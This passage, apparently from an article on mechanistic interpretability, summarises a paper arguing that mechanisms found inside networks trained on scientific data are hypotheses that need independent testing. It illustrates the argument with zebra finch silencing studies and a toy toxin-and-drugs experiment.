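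### From a mechanism to a hypothesis

Méloux and colleagues do not intend their framework for exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address such work in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focusing on researchers who train a network on scientific data and study its internal workings to learn about the subject. The network's computation may differ from the process that generated the data, so they treat any mechanism found in the network as a source of hypotheses. Testing these requires independent evidence, such as new data or experiments.

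Their principles are meant to make the hypotheses precise. Researchers should ask how far a result depends on how they measured it, and whether they are looking at the right level, such as single neurons or larger circuits. They should distinguish information that a network uses from information it merely contains, and evidence that a part matters from evidence of what it does. They should then work out how the parts fit together and what stays the same in other networks.

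A proven interaction shows that the network uses two features jointly, but not what each does. Hu and colleagues illustrate this difference with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Silencing may mainly disturb other circuits, so the immediate disruption alone doesn't show that the region is essential for singing. Experiments that silence genes could mislead in a similar way.

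In the small network, the formula for h2 does show what the features do. Suppose F measures health, x2 is the dose of a toxin, and x1 and x3 are the doses of two drugs. The interaction then arises because either drug can block the toxin. This hypothesis predicts that the two drugs together will help less than the sum of their separate benefits when the toxin is present, and that their benefits will add up when it is absent. An experiment with eight groups, one for each combination of the toxin and the two drugs, could test both predictions. If the drugs interacted just as strongly without the toxin, the hypothesis would be wrong, although the proof about the network would still hold.
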